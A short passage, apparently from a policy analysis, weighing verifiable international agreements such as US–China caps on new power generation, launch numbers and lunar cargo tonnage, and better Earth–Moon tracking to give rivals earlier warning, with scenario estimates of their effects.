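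Agreements about physical things should be easier to check than agreements about software. Forethought suggests that the United States could pledge to build only a certain amount of new power generation each year for as long as China did the same. Limits on launches would work similarly. A cap at the 145 flights a year in current US licences and applications would delay line B by about ten years in the middle case. A cap on lunar cargo alone would be less restrictive, because ordinary satellites could still fly.

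A cap on lunar cargo would have to start before anyone landed a seed, because a later cap would protect the leader. Under a limit of 900 tonnes a year, a rival in the middle case could close a gap of at most about 2,600 tonnes.

Better monitoring would give rivals more warning. CSIS (2024) found little ability to track objects between Earth and the Moon. If better tracking revealed a rival's project a year sooner, the industry responding to it could be about 1.4 times as large in the middle case and eight times as large in the fast case.
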